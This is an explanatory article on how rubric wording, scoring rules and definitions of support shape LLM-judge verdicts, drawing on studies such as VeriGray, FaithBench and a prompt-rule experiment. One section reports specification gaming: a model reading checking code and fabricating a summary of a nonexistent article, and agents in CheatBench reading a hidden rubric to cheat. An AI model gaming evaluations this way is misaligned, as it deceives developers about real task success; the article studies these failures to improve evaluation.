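# Specification gaming and rubric wording effects in LLM-as-judge evaluation

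## What a rubric asks of a language model judge

A language model judge, or LLM judge, is a language model that grades a piece of text against written instructions. The text usually comes from another model and might be a summary of an article, a reply to a medical question, a long research report, or the log of a coding agent at work. The instructions usually include a rubric, which is a list of requirements, or criteria, like a teacher's marking scheme for an essay. Papers on training models often call the judge a verifier.

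Developers use language model judges where no exact check exists. A program can compare the answer to an arithmetic problem with the correct number, or run tests on a piece of code, but it cannot settle whether a reply to a patient covers the warnings it should. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that quality in medicine or science depends on accuracy, completeness, relevance, safety and reasoning. Human experts can grade such replies, but slowly. Peng, Qi and colleagues needed about 500 hours of skilled annotators' time to settle 2,458 yes-or-no verdicts for *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), or roughly twelve minutes per verdict. This makes language model judges attractive as what *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes as "scalable, low-cost proxies for humans". Developers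 use their verdicts to compare models, filter training data, monitor systems in use, and supply the reward in reinforcement learning, which trains a model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

### What the judge receives and returns

The judge relies only on its prompt and what it learned in training. A full judge prompt contains the task (the user's question or instruction), the answer to grade, a source to check the answer against, the rubric or one criterion from it, rules for applying it, and a format for the reply. Many prompts leave one of these out.

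*Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) prompts the model to act as a strict verifier and gives it the original request, the response and a single criterion. The judge must consider only that criterion, treat partial satisfaction as failure, distinguish "at least" from "exactly", and prioritize meaning over keyword overlap. It replies with a 1 or a 0 and one short reason. The prompt includes no source, so the judge checks only whether the response does what the criterion describes.

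When a judge is given a source, the kind of source varies widely. In *BenGER* (2026), a test of legal reasoning in German law, the judge reads the task, a reference solution and the candidate's solution, then scores ten dimensions ranging from the correctness of the result to terminology. The judge in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) compares a summary with its source article. The prompt defines a hallucination as information the article does not support, and the judge returns the exact unsupported words with its reasons. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, study short reference answers to general-knowledge questions, where a correct reply can easily contain true details that the reference lacks.

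The rules for applying a criterion can determine whether an answer passes. In the grading prompt that Mahmoud and colleagues use, a criterion with several parts fails if any part is missing, but if it introduces its list with "such as" or "including", one item is enough. For example, an answer that mentions only LED bulbs meets a criterion that asks for ways to save household electricity, "such as" bulbs, thermostats and unplugged devices, but it would fail if "such as" were removed. The default prompt in *Autorubric*, an open-source grading framework (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), lets an answer satisfy a criterion through "logical implications", while *Not All Criteria Matter* requires the criterion to be "clearly and completely" satisfied. Rubrics are natural-language texts, as Shan and Shao (2026) stress in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, and their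 wording, formatting and reply format can all change the scores.

Most judges return a yes or a no on each criterion, with a sentence of explanation. Rao and Callison-Burch add a third verdict, "cannot assess", for cases such as a missing attachment. The framework's user then chooses whether to skip that criterion, score it zero, give partial credit or count it as a failure. Rao and Callison-Burch also warn that a judge's explanation is a rationalisation after the fact. It helps a human audit the verdict, but it is weak evidence of how the model reached it.

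Some designers give the model one criterion per call, and others give it the whole rubric. Rao and Callison-Burch separate the criteria so that an impression formed on one does not affect the next. Mahmoud and colleagues grade all of them at once, and when they tried single criteria on a medical sample, agreement with human experts changed by less than 1.5 percentage points. But Peng and colleagues found that on coding logs, which average about 49,000 tokens (word fragments), every judge they tested lost accuracy with four or five criteria in a call, often by ten points or more. On research reports, which are about a seventh as long, the changes were small, with some gains and some losses. The length of the material probably matters more here than the number of criteria.

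### From verdicts to a score

Suppose the task is to summarise what happened to the patients in a clinical trial, and the source is one sentence from a report: "Of 120 patients enrolled, 30 withdrew and the rest completed the trial." One answer reads "90 patients completed the trial." Another reads "The 30 patients withdrew because of side effects." The number 90 is not in the source, but it follows by subtraction. The claim about side effects does not follow, because patients also leave trials for other reasons, such as moving house.

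Suppose the rubric has three criteria:

- weight +5: the answer gives the number of patients who completed the trial;
- weight +3: the answer gives the number who withdrew;
- weight −2: the answer makes a claim that the source does not support.

A negative weight marks something undesirable. The judge still reports only whether the description fits, so "yes" on the last criterion is bad news for the answer. Mahmoud and colleagues turn such verdicts into a score between 0 and 1. Write $w_k$ for the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ for the verdict, which is 1 if the judge finds that the criterion holds and 0 if not. Then

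$$R = \frac{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k\, g_k \;+\; \sum_{k:\,w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

The score is the combined weight of the good things present and the bad things avoided, divided by the total weight of all the criteria, here 10. The first answer gives the completions, omits the withdrawals and invents nothing, so it scores (5 + 0 + 2)/10 = 0.7. The second scores (0 + 3 + 0)/10 = 0.3.

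Scores can also be combined in other ways. Rao and Callison-Burch subtract the penalties from the positive points, divide by the total positive weight, and clip the result to between 0 and 1. Under the judge prompt in *CL-bench* (2026), a test of how well models learn from material in their prompts, an answer scores 1 if it satisfies every requirement and 0 otherwise.

| Scoring rule | "90 completed" | "Because of side effects" | Blank page |
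|---|---|---|---|
| Share of total weight (Mahmoud and colleagues) | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Penalties subtracted (Rao and Callison-Burch) | 0.625 | 0.125 | 0 |
| All or nothing (*CL-bench*) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The blank page scores 0.2 under the first rule because it also contains no unsupported claims. Under the third rule, both answers score zero, and a single mistaken verdict would give an otherwise perfect answer a zero too.

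A judge can easily make mistakes even in this small case. A judge that looks for "90" in the source and does not find it will call the first answer's claim unsupported, and the score will drop from 0.7 to 0.5. Another judge might reason that if 90 of the 120 patients completed the trial, then 30 withdrew, and so also credit the first answer with giving the number of withdrawals. This raises the score to 1.0, although the answer never mentions withdrawals. Both mistakes involve the same subtraction, but the first judge rejects an inference the answer made from its source, while the second credits the answer with an inference the judge made itself.

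### Wrongful rejection and wrongful credit

A judge makes a wrongful rejection when it fails an answer that deserves to pass, and gives wrongful credit when it passes one that deserves to fail. A rubric's author who is worried about invented claims might add a rule that the source must explicitly state every claim in the answer. Under that rule, a judge rejects both answers about the trial. It is right to reject the answer with the side effects, but it wrongfully rejects the one with the 90.

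The usual names for these errors, "false positive" and "false negative", have opposite meanings in research on hallucination and research on rubrics. In hallucination research, the positive case is a hallucination, so a false positive is a correct answer that the judge condemned. In rubric research, the positive case is a satisfied criterion, so a false positive is undeserved credit. Valjakka and colleagues use the first sense when they report that GPT-5-mini made 70 false positives and 3 false negatives on a set of 300 answers, which means it was far too harsh. Mahmoud and colleagues use the second when they report false positives in 19.8% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on science answers and false negatives in 4.4%, which means it was far too generous. With negative criteria, a false positive in the rubric sense lowers the score. For example, an answer loses points when the judge wrongly marks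 "makes an unsupported claim" as true.

A single accuracy figure doesn't show whether a judge's errors are mostly wrong passes or wrong fails. Peng and colleagues therefore measure balanced accuracy, which averages the share of met criteria that the judge passes and the share of unmet criteria that it fails. A judge that failed everything would score 50%. The best judges in their test reached 94.7% on research reports and 89.4% on coding logs. Individual human annotators did about as well, averaging 94.5% and 90.5% against the final agreed labels. These results make a fair case for using judges, though roughly one verdict in ten or twenty is still wrong.

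Strictness, meaning how much a judge requires before it passes an answer, is different from how well the judge tells good answers from bad. A stricter instruction may simply make the judge pass fewer bad answers and reject more good ones.

### The rubric as a proxy

Even a judge that made no errors would measure only what the rubric describes. Whoever wrote the trial rubric wants an informative and truthful summary, and the three criteria are a rough proxy for that. Adding detail does not close the gap entirely. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* cites an OpenAI rubric for detecting political bias that is fairly detailed but relies on terms that political traditions disagree about, such as "legitimate viewpoints" and "appropriate coverage". In borderline cases, the judge still has to decide what those terms cover.

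A proxy becomes less reliable when someone optimises for it. This is known as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. In model training, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a high proxy score goes along with real quality at first. As optimisation continues, training can shift the model towards outputs that raise the score while real quality gets worse.

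Researchers call the resulting behaviour specification gaming, or often reward hacking. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define it as behaviour that meets the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome, and they gathered around 60 examples. In one, researchers wanted a simulated robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face when the arm was not touching the block. Stacking is difficult, and the arm instead flipped the red block upside down, which put the bottom face on top and earned the reward. Krakovna and colleagues blame the specification, not the learning algorithm. They note that a fuller version would also require the top face to be above the bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block, so the original reward was like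 a rubric with two of its three criteria missing.

Another of their cases involves a human grader instead of a formula. A simulated hand being trained from human feedback to grasp an object learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that the person watching thought it had a grip. A model can exploit a rubric score in both ways, by taking advantage of what the rubric omits or of what the judge fails to notice. Rubric gaming is specification gaming in which the stated objective is a judge's rubric score, and the pressure towards it is greatest when developers train a model on those scores.

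Current language models game specifications too. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) counts an action as gaming if it scores highly on an evaluation function but developers or users did not intend it. In one of the paper's tests, a model must complete a batch of tasks, one of which is an empty file, and an automatic check looks only at whether every task has an answer in the right format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the checking code and then made up a summary of an article that did not exist. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine recent agents assignments with a planted chance to cheat, and overall cheating rates ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7. In its drawing competition, where agents could cheat by reading the hidden rubric, Grok 4.7 tried to read it every time and Opus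 5.5 never did.

A judge that fails "90 patients completed the trial" because the source never prints the number 90 resembles the robot arm in that it follows the literal wording and misses the purpose. But the arm flipped the block because flipping earned reward, while the judge gains nothing from this verdict, whatever rewards shaped it in training. The second half of the test from Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues therefore does not apply. Over-literal judging needs no incentive, and researchers do not usually call it gaming. Peng and colleagues classify it as "requirement expansion", in which a judge imposes demands that the rubric does not contain, such as particular wording. GPT-5.4 did this often on coding logs, where it treated optional conditions as compulsory.

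Fixing one of the two problems can make the other worse. If an author tells the judge to accept reasonable inferences, the judge will accept the 90, but it may also infer that patients who leave a drug trial early have probably had side effects.

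## What counts as support for a claim

An instruction to accept reasonable inferences leaves the judge to decide which inferences are reasonable. In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) tried to replace that decision with exact definitions for summaries. They used the definitions to label about two thousand summary sentences by hand and published the labeled sentences as a test set, VeriGray.

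### The VeriGray labels

$D$ is the source document and $s$ is one sentence of the summary. $D \models s$ means that the document logically implies the sentence, and $D \models \neg s$ means that the document implies the sentence is false. $E$ stands for true facts from outside the document. It excludes knowledge of the language, such as word meanings, grammar and conversational conventions, because Ding and colleagues treat this knowledge as part of any document.

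The examples below are claims about the trial report, which reads in full, "Of 120 patients enrolled, 30 withdrew and the rest completed the trial."

| Label | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly supported | $D \models s$, and every event, relation or state in $s$ has an equivalent in $D$ | "Thirty of the 120 patients dropped out." |
| Implicitly supported | $D \models s$, but something in $s$ has no equivalent in $D$ | "90 patients completed the trial." |
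| Out-dependent | $D \not\models s$, but $D \cup E \models s$ | "Thirty patients withdrew from the Oslo trial" (a public register places the trial in Oslo) |
| Fabricated | $D \not\models s$, $D \not\models \neg s$ and $D \cup E \not\models s$ | "The 30 patients withdrew because of side effects." |
| Contradicting | $D \models \neg s$ | "All 120 patients completed the trial." |
| Ambiguous | Different readings lead to different labels | "All the patients did not complete the trial." |

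Annotators label each sentence using a decision tree. A sentence with no factual content, such as an offer of more detail, gets the label "no fact". For any other sentence, the annotator checks whether the document alone implies it. If it does, the support is explicit when everything in the sentence has a counterpart in the document, and implicit otherwise. The claim about 90 patients is implicitly supported because deriving it from the document requires a subtraction.

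If the document rules the sentence out, the annotator labels it contradicting. If the document neither implies the sentence nor rules it out, the annotator looks for an outside fact that, combined with the document, would imply it. The sentence is out-dependent if there is such a fact and fabricated if there isn't. For an ambiguous sentence, the annotator goes through the decision tree once per reading and keeps all the labels. For example, if the source says that some patients finished a trial and others dropped out, "All the patients did not complete the trial" is supported when read as "some dropped out" but contradicting when read as "nobody finished".

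Ding and colleagues use a golf example to motivate the out-dependent label. According to a news article, Jack Nicklaus got a green jacket in 1963 and his sixth in 1986. A model's summary includes the claim that he has won the Masters Tournament six times. A reader who knows that the Masters winner gets a green jacket will find the claim fully supported, while a reader who doesn't will find nothing in that passage about winning a tournament. Under the definitions, both should label the claim out-dependent, because it follows from the article only when someone adds the fact about the jacket.

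The out-dependent label depends on facts about the world as well as the text. Suppose a fuller report of the trial, outside $D$, records that all 30 patients left because of side effects. The claim about side effects would then be out-dependent rather than fabricated, even if the model that wrote it was guessing. The label also covers true additions unrelated to the source. $D \cup E$ implies that Paris is the capital of France whatever $D$ is about, so that sentence would be out-dependent in a summary of the trial. A developer can therefore infer from the label that a claim is true, but not that it belongs in the summary.

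### How often the middle cases occur

Ding and colleagues built VeriGray from documents and summaries that Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) had labelled in *FaithBench*. They discarded the old labels and added summaries from GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B, for a total of 412 summaries with 2,044 sentences. Two graduate students in language processing labelled the sentences after studying worked examples and passing a quiz. They had to support each out-dependent label with a reliable web page for the missing fact, and each unfaithful label with evidence from the document and an explanation of their reasoning. A second annotator then reviewed each label.

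Finally, five language model judges graded every sentence except those the students had labelled ambiguous or out-dependent, and the students rechecked any sentence where a judge disagreed with them. This check could add sentences to the out-dependent class but not remove any. GPT-5 was one of the five judges, which may have biased the labels slightly towards its verdicts before Ding and colleagues tested it on them.

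Of the sentences, 61% had explicit support and 13% had implicit support. Another 9% were out-dependent, meaning they relied on true facts from outside the document, and fewer than 1% were ambiguous. Fabrications made up 12% and contradictions roughly 3%. Even judges that never misread a text would therefore report very different failure rates under different rules. A judge would fail about 15% of these sentences if it accepted true outside facts, about 24% if it relied on the document alone, and about 37% if it required explicit statements.

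About 6% of the sentences in GPT-5's summaries were unfaithful, while 16% were out-dependent or ambiguous, so the choice of rule for what counts as support matters more than the errors do.

The middle classes were also the hardest for models to detect. Ding and colleagues gave several models the definitions and asked them to label each sentence. The best, GPT-5 with access to the web pages the annotators had collected, reached a balanced accuracy of 83.6% on sentences that were clearly faithful or unfaithful. But every model missed most of the ambiguous and out-dependent sentences, and usually labeled the out-dependent ones as supported. Ding and colleagues suspect that the models use facts from their training without flagging them as outside knowledge, as the golf fan did. Access to the web pages made GPT-5's out-dependent labels more reliable but did not help it find more of these sentences.

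The prompt may be part of the problem, since it refers to five options but lists seven. These models are also from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

Ding and colleagues gave GPT-5 the web pages and accepted only the sentences it labelled "explicitly supported". These made up over 60% of all the sentences, and fewer than 4% of them were hallucinations. A developer could accept such sentences automatically and have a person check the rest.

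### FaithBench's benign and questionable labels

Bao and colleagues had already tried to deal with the same borderline cases. They collected 660 summaries, written by ten models, on which automatic detectors tended to disagree, and eleven annotators marked the suspect passages. A clear hallucination is "benign" if world knowledge, common sense or logical reasoning supports it, so that a reader finds it acceptable or even welcome. Otherwise it is "unwanted". A passage is "questionable" if its classification "may differ depending on whom you ask".

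Which labels count affects how the models rank. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had unwanted hallucinations in 49% of its summaries, which put it fourth of ten. When Bao and colleagues also counted questionable and benign hallucinations, its rate rose to 84% and it fell to joint seventh. With the same change, GPT-4o lost first place to the older GPT-3.5-Turbo.

Ding and colleagues object that the two middle labels are too vague to apply consistently, and they relabelled several cases to show this. In one, the source mentions the 46th year of the Booker Prize, and the summary calls it the 2014 prize. All of FaithBench's annotators marked this as consistent with the source, but working out the year takes outside knowledge. In another, the source says Turkey insists that a jet ignored warnings to leave "its airspace", which becomes Syrian airspace in the summary. All the annotators marked this as unwanted,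 but Ding and colleagues call it ambiguous because "its" could refer to either country.

The annotators agreed less on borderline cases. Bao and colleagues measured agreement of 0.75 for distinguishing consistent from unwanted summaries, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. The figure fell to 0.58 when they grouped benign summaries with consistent ones and added "questionable" as a separate class. They take this as evidence that borderline hallucinations are subjective and need their own labels, though they admit that the field needs a better scheme.

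The objection is strongest against "benign". Its definition groups logical reasoning with world knowledge, so an annotator could mark "90 patients completed the trial" as a benign hallucination even though it is not a hallucination. The definition also depends on whether a reader would welcome the addition, and readers want different things from a summary. "Questionable" is harder to fault because it only records disagreement.

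Ding and colleagues do not always follow their own definitions either. One summary of a story about a chemical plant describes a July 2013 explosion as the plant's last. They label this claim out-dependent because only outside knowledge can show whether the explosion was the last, but their definition also requires outside knowledge to confirm that it was.

A deeper problem with VeriGray is its distinction between knowing a language and knowing the world. To a golf fan, "wearing the green jacket" means winning the Masters, much as "taking the throne" means becoming monarch. If that is part of the phrase's meaning, the claim about Nicklaus needs no outside fact to support it.

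### Strict logic or the typical reader

Researchers on language and inference have argued about where to draw this line since 2005. In formal semantics, one statement entails another if the second is true in every possible world where the first is true. Ido Dagan, Oren Glickman and Bernardo Magnini chose a looser standard for a public competition in recognising "textual entailment". In PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005), they defined a text as entailing a hypothesis if people would typically infer the hypothesis from the text's meaning, given a common understanding of language and common background knowledge.

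Very probable inferences count as true under this definition. One of the competition's texts describes a shootout at Guadalajara airport in May 1993 that killed a cardinal, and the hypothesis is that he died in 1993. Dagan and colleagues acknowledge that he could have been badly wounded and died the following year, but they mark the pair as true because the context suggests otherwise. The second competition's guidelines, reproduced in *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (2020), also let annotators assume common knowledge, such as that a company has a chief executive or that a country's president is one of its citizens.

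MacCartney (2009), in *Natural Language Inference*, gives an example that resembles an ordinary summary. In the text, several airlines in a poll "saw costs grow more than expected", and the hypothesis is that some companies in the poll reported cost increases. An ordinary person would probably accept the hypothesis, although the airlines might have seen their costs rise without reporting it.

Annie Zaenen, Lauri Karttunen and Richard Crouch objected to the definition in 2005. According to *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, 2019), the three wanted it to limit how much world knowledge an inference may use, and wanted annotators to separate what a text entails from what it merely suggests. Christopher Manning replied in 2006 that the task should feel natural to people without training, and that language technology should model the inferences people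 make in practice. *Similarity between Units of Natural Language* (2022) gives his standard as what a human "would be happy to infer" from a text, and calls it probably the loosest definition of the task.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski describe the choice as between a precise standard that may be impractical and a natural one that may be ill-defined. Researchers never formally settled the question, but most later datasets followed Manning. According to *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), labels still depend on what typical annotators perceive to follow.

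There may be no typical reader. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski showed about 500 pairs of sentences to 50 people each and asked how likely the second sentence was, given the first. If disagreements were only noise, the ratings for each pair should cluster around a single value. To test this, the researchers fitted one model with a single cluster and another that allowed several, then compared how well each predicted held-out ratings. The models performed about equally well on most pairs, but where they differed, the one with several clusters usually predicted better. This suggests that some sentences divide readers into groups with different interpretations. Adding annotators and taking a majority vote would hide such a division without resolving it.

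AIS (Attributable to Identified Sources) is a widely used framework for deciding whether a source supports a generated statement. Ding and colleagues similarly object that it relies on an idealised "generic hearer", while real annotators differ in culture and expertise. A language model judge is an odd substitute for this hearer, since it has been trained on text about golf, law and medicine. If it is told to judge what a typical reader would infer, it may credit connections that few readers would make.

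Strict logic doesn't provide a clean alternative. Korman, Mack and colleagues (2018) point out in *Defining Textual Entailment* that a self-contradictory text logically implies everything, and that a few axioms imply theorems nobody has yet proved. It would be strange to say that the text conveys all of these. In other cases, strict logic is too narrow. "There are Algerians in Paris" does not strictly imply that there are Algerians in France, since Paris could in principle become part of another country. Korman and colleagues still count this as textual entailment because readers know where Paris is, while VeriGray's definitions would make it out-dependent.

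Korman and colleagues propose that a text entails a hypothesis if a typical reader would be *justified* in inferring it from what the text expresses. Many readers might assume that patients who left a drug trial had side effects, but a report that they left does not justify that inference. The revised definition still relies on background knowledge and does not specify how much of it a judge should use.

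*Entailed Between the Lines* (Havaldar, Alvari and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind and the University of Pennsylvania, keeps the loose standard but marks which inferences need an extra step. It calls an entailment explicit if it follows from the wording and grammar, and implied if the reader also needs logic, world knowledge, conversational convention or an understanding of figurative language. In one example, a man who has forgotten his shopping bag grumbles and tells the cashier that he needs to buy one. It is explicit that he needs a bag and implied that the shop does not give bags away. The implied class covers both the subtraction in the trial and the green jacket, two cases that VeriGray separates.

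Havaldar and colleagues found that with three of four standard training datasets, a model recognised only 50 to 53% of implied entailments, compared with 90 to 97% of explicit ones. Fewer than a tenth of the entailments in those datasets were implied. A checker trained on such data would therefore tend to reject correct inferences even without instructions to be strict. To fix this, they built a dataset of 40,000 hypotheses, mostly about conversations and social situations, but they caution that it may not carry over to medical or legal text.

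### The answer's inference and the judge's inference

All these definitions concern whether a source supports a claim. For example, the answer's claim that "90 patients completed the trial" is an inference from the source, and the judge only has to check it. But the judge also makes an inference itself when it decides whether what the answer says meets a criterion.

Suppose a patient asks about a medicine, and one criterion requires the reply to warn against alcohol. The reply reads, "Avoid anything that strains your liver while you take this." A judge might reason that alcohol strains the liver and mark the criterion as met.

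Both inferences are sound, but the two readers need different things. Someone reading the trial summary sees the number 90 and only needs it to be right. The patient sees no mention of alcohol and may not think of it. Logical implication is therefore a good way to check the trial summary, but not to check whether a reply covers a point. If it were enough, a student who copied out the axioms from the example by Korman and colleagues would earn full marks for the theorem, and an answer that contradicted itself would satisfy every criterion in the rubric.

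A rule against inference causes the opposite problem. "Credit only what the text explicitly states" works well for the warning about alcohol, as long as the judge accepts paraphrases such as "don't drink". If the judge applies the same rule to the trial summary, it rejects the figure of 90 because the text doesn't state it explicitly. Some criteria also require the judge to make inferences. To decide whether a recommended dose is safe, the judge needs medical facts that may not be in the reply or the rubric.

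The instruction "allow reasonable inferences" does not, on its own, make clear which of the two steps it applies to. Rao and Callison-Burch's default prompt is clearer because its phrase "logical implications" refers to the judge's step from answer to criterion.

The judge's own inference can also cause it to reject a supported claim. Suppose a longer report states that 30 patients described side effects and later withdrew, but doesn't say why they withdrew. An answer reads "30 patients withdrew after reporting side effects." The judge takes "after" to mean "because of", finds no cause in the report and marks the claim as unsupported. An annotator using VeriGray's labels could call the sentence ambiguous, since only one of its readings has support. Telling the judge to accept inferences in the answer would not prevent this mistake, because the answer contains none.

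## How literal criteria reject correct inferences

Evaluators usually want a judge to check whether an answer's claims are correct. A criterion such as "the source supports every claim" instead has the judge check whether the source states or implies each claim. The two checks usually lead to the same verdict, but they can differ when the source doesn't cover a correct claim, or when it implies the claim and the judge looks only for an explicit statement.

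A judge can therefore be literal to two degrees. A stricter judge accepts only explicit statements, so it rejects "90 patients completed the trial" even though the reference implies it. That is a mistake on any ordinary reading of "supports". A less strict judge accepts this claim but rejects the true claim that the trial took place in Oslo, which the reference neither states nor implies. The second rejection is a mistake only if the evaluator wants answers to include true information beyond the reference. Most measurements of wrongful rejection concern claims of this second kind, because they come from question-answering tests whose reference answers are a few words long and imply very little.

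### Two labelling rules

Valjakka and colleagues write the two tasks as rules for labelling an answer $a$, given a set of reference answers $R$. Write $C(a)$ for the set of claims in the answer. Each rule returns 1 if the answer contains a hallucination and 0 if it doesn't:

$$y_{\text{faith}}(a,R)=1 \iff \text{for some } c\in C(a),\ R\not\models c$$

$$y_{\text{fact}}(a,R)=1 \iff \text{for some } c\in C(a),\ \text{either } R\models\neg c \text{ or } c \text{ is a false specific detail}$$

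Under the faithfulness rule, $y_{\text{faith}}$, an answer fails if it makes any claim that the reference does not imply. Under the correctness rule, $y_{\text{fact}}$, it fails only if it contradicts the reference or gets a specific detail wrong, such as a date or a name. Suppose the question is "What is the capital of France?" and the reference answer is "Paris".

| Answer | $y_{\text{faith}}$ | $y_{\text{fact}}$ |
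|---|---|---|
| "Paris." | 0 | 0 |
| "Paris, founded in 1887." | 1 | 1 |
| "Lyon." | 1 | 1 |
| "Paris, which lies on the Seine." | 1 | 0 |

The rules give different results only for the Seine, a true detail that the reference lacks. A judge that applies the faithfulness rule when the evaluator wants the correctness rule will reject every answer that includes such a detail. One unsupported claim is enough to fail an answer, so longer answers are at greater risk, and a model that adds a sentence of accurate background does worse than one that replies in a single word.

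Applied strictly, the formulas also disagree about vague claims. "Paris, a lovely city" fails the faithfulness rule but passes the correctness rule because it contains no specific detail that could be wrong. An answer passes the correctness rule if it contains no factual error, so a useless answer such as "I am not sure" also passes.

### What happened when the rule changed

To measure the effect, Valjakka and colleagues took 300 questions in roughly equal numbers from TriviaQA, HotpotQA and TruthfulQA. HotpotQA's questions require combining several facts, and TruthfulQA's invite popular misconceptions. Three small open models (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B) each answered every question, producing 900 answers. An annotator labelled all of them under the correctness rule, checking the reference first and looking up anything the reference didn't settle. By these labels, 499 answers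 were acceptable and 401 contained a hallucination.

A second annotator independently labelled 300 of the answers and agreed with the first on 90% of them. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was 0.81.

Seven language model judges then labelled the answers under three prompts:

- **p1, the faithfulness prompt,** defines a hallucination as any claim "not supported by, or contradicted by, the reference answer", and forbids outside knowledge.
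- **p2, the correctness prompt,** counts only contradictions and false specific details. It tells the judge that "absent" does not mean "contradicted", and sets out a decision tree of five questions.
- **p3, the extended correctness prompt,** adds instructions for special cases, such as a reference answer that reads "unknown".

The table adds up the errors that each judge made across the three sets of answers under p1 and p2.

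| Judge | Acceptable answers rejected, of 499: p1 | p2 | Hallucinated answers passed, of 401: p1 | p2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 381 | 76 | 4 | 47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 278 | 95 | 48 | 122 |
| GPT-5-mini | 255 | 58 | 15 | 66 |
| Llama-3-8B | 216 | 26 | 108 | 260 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 181 | 51 | 61 | 136 |
| GPT-5-nano | 172 | 65 | 50 | 90 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84 | 54 | 43 | 58 |

Under the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 rejected three quarters of the acceptable answers. On the answers from Mistral-7B, which tended to be longer, it rejected 144 of 147, and its agreement with the annotator was 0.02, about what guessing would achieve. The correctness prompt raised agreement on the same answers to 0.62. On the other two sets, agreement under this prompt reached 0.77 and 0.78, close to the agreement between the two human annotators.

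Every judge also passed more hallucinated answers under the correctness prompt. The change was still worthwhile for GPT-5.4, which wrongly rejected 305 fewer answers and wrongly credited 43 more. It worked poorly for Llama-3-8B, whose agreement with the annotator improved on the Gemma answers but fell on the other two sets. On the Mistral answers, Llama-3-8B missed 117 of 153 hallucinations. It could apply the rule in simple cases, since all seven judges passed a six-case test that included a correct answer with a true addition, but on realistic answers it seems mostly to have become more lenient.

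Claude Opus 4.7's agreement barely changed, rising from between 0.69 and 0.74 under the faithfulness prompt to between 0.71 and 0.76. It apparently accepted many true additions even when instructed to use only the reference. This makes it the best judge in the table under p1, but only because the evaluators wanted something other than what p1 specifies. If they had meant p1 literally, GPT-5.4 might well have been the better judge. Valjakka and colleagues do not know why the two models interpreted the same prompt so differently, and they conclude that evaluators still need a clear criterion when they use a more capable model.

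The extended prompt, p3, was no better overall than p2. This suggests the extra instructions mattered less than the rule, but p1 and p2 also differ in length and layout. To separate these effects, Valjakka and colleagues wrote two more prompts. One put the faithfulness rule into a decision tree, and the other cut the correctness rule to a short definition. GPT-5-mini then labelled all 900 answers under each of the four prompts.

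| Rule | Layout | Agreement (kappa) | Acceptable answers rejected | Hallucinated answers passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Short | 0.41 | 266 | 13 |
| Faithfulness | Decision tree | 0.31 | 317 | 15 |
| Correctness | Short | 0.71 | 60 | 67 |
| Correctness | Decision tree | 0.74 | 56 | 60 |

Changing the rule made a large difference in both layouts. Adding a decision tree barely changed judgments under the correctness rule but made those under the faithfulness rule harsher, probably because the judge applied that rule more thoroughly. The short correctness prompt includes the sentence "Information absent from the reference is not a hallucination if it is true" and drops the ban on outside knowledge, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from each change. The two changes would be hard to separate because a judge needs outside knowledge to tell whether an absent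 detail is true.

In another test, Valjakka and colleagues removed the additions from a sample of answers and compared the verdicts under the faithfulness prompt before and after. The share of acceptable answers rejected fell from 52.9% to 23.2%. True additions therefore explain much of the problem, but over two fifths of the wrongful rejections remained without them.

The study's main results rest on only one annotator's labels, and the answers come from small models that are now old. A length limit cut off 258 answers, and judges agreed less with the annotator on these. However, switching from p1 to p2 helped GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.4 on both complete and truncated answers, and the effect is too large for a few doubtful labels to explain.

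### When the reference is incomplete

Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) found the same pattern with different judges in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*. They studied answers to trivia and search-engine questions from EVOUNA, a dataset that labels answers by comparing them with a list of references. After having annotators look up the facts without seeing the references, they estimated that about 30% of the answers EVOUNA marks as wrong are factually correct.

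Language model judges that saw only the references had the same problem. Allowing a judge to accept true additions helps little if it can't determine whether they are true. Feng and colleagues tested three such judges, which scored answers from 0 to 1. On average, the judges deducted 0.16 to 0.20 from correct answers but gave incorrect ones only 0.03 to 0.07. In earlier development work, the team had collected 26 correct answers that EVOUNA marks as wrong. Judges with only the references gave these an average of about 0.3, while judges that also received retrieved facts gave them 0.65 to 0.78.

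Feng and colleagues also show that wrongly rejecting correct answers can distort a later decision. They used exact matching, the most literal grader possible, to choose a rule for when a system should trust its own answers. Exact matching had marked 48 of 115 correct answers as wrong, so it led to rules that lowered the system's confidence. At one threshold, the chosen rules withheld 57 more correct answers per 100 and blocked only 8 more wrong ones. The effect was much smaller on a fresh set of questions and may have been zero. On the pooled answers from the first set, every language model judge they tried led to the same choice as the human labels, so the damage depends on how literal the grader is.

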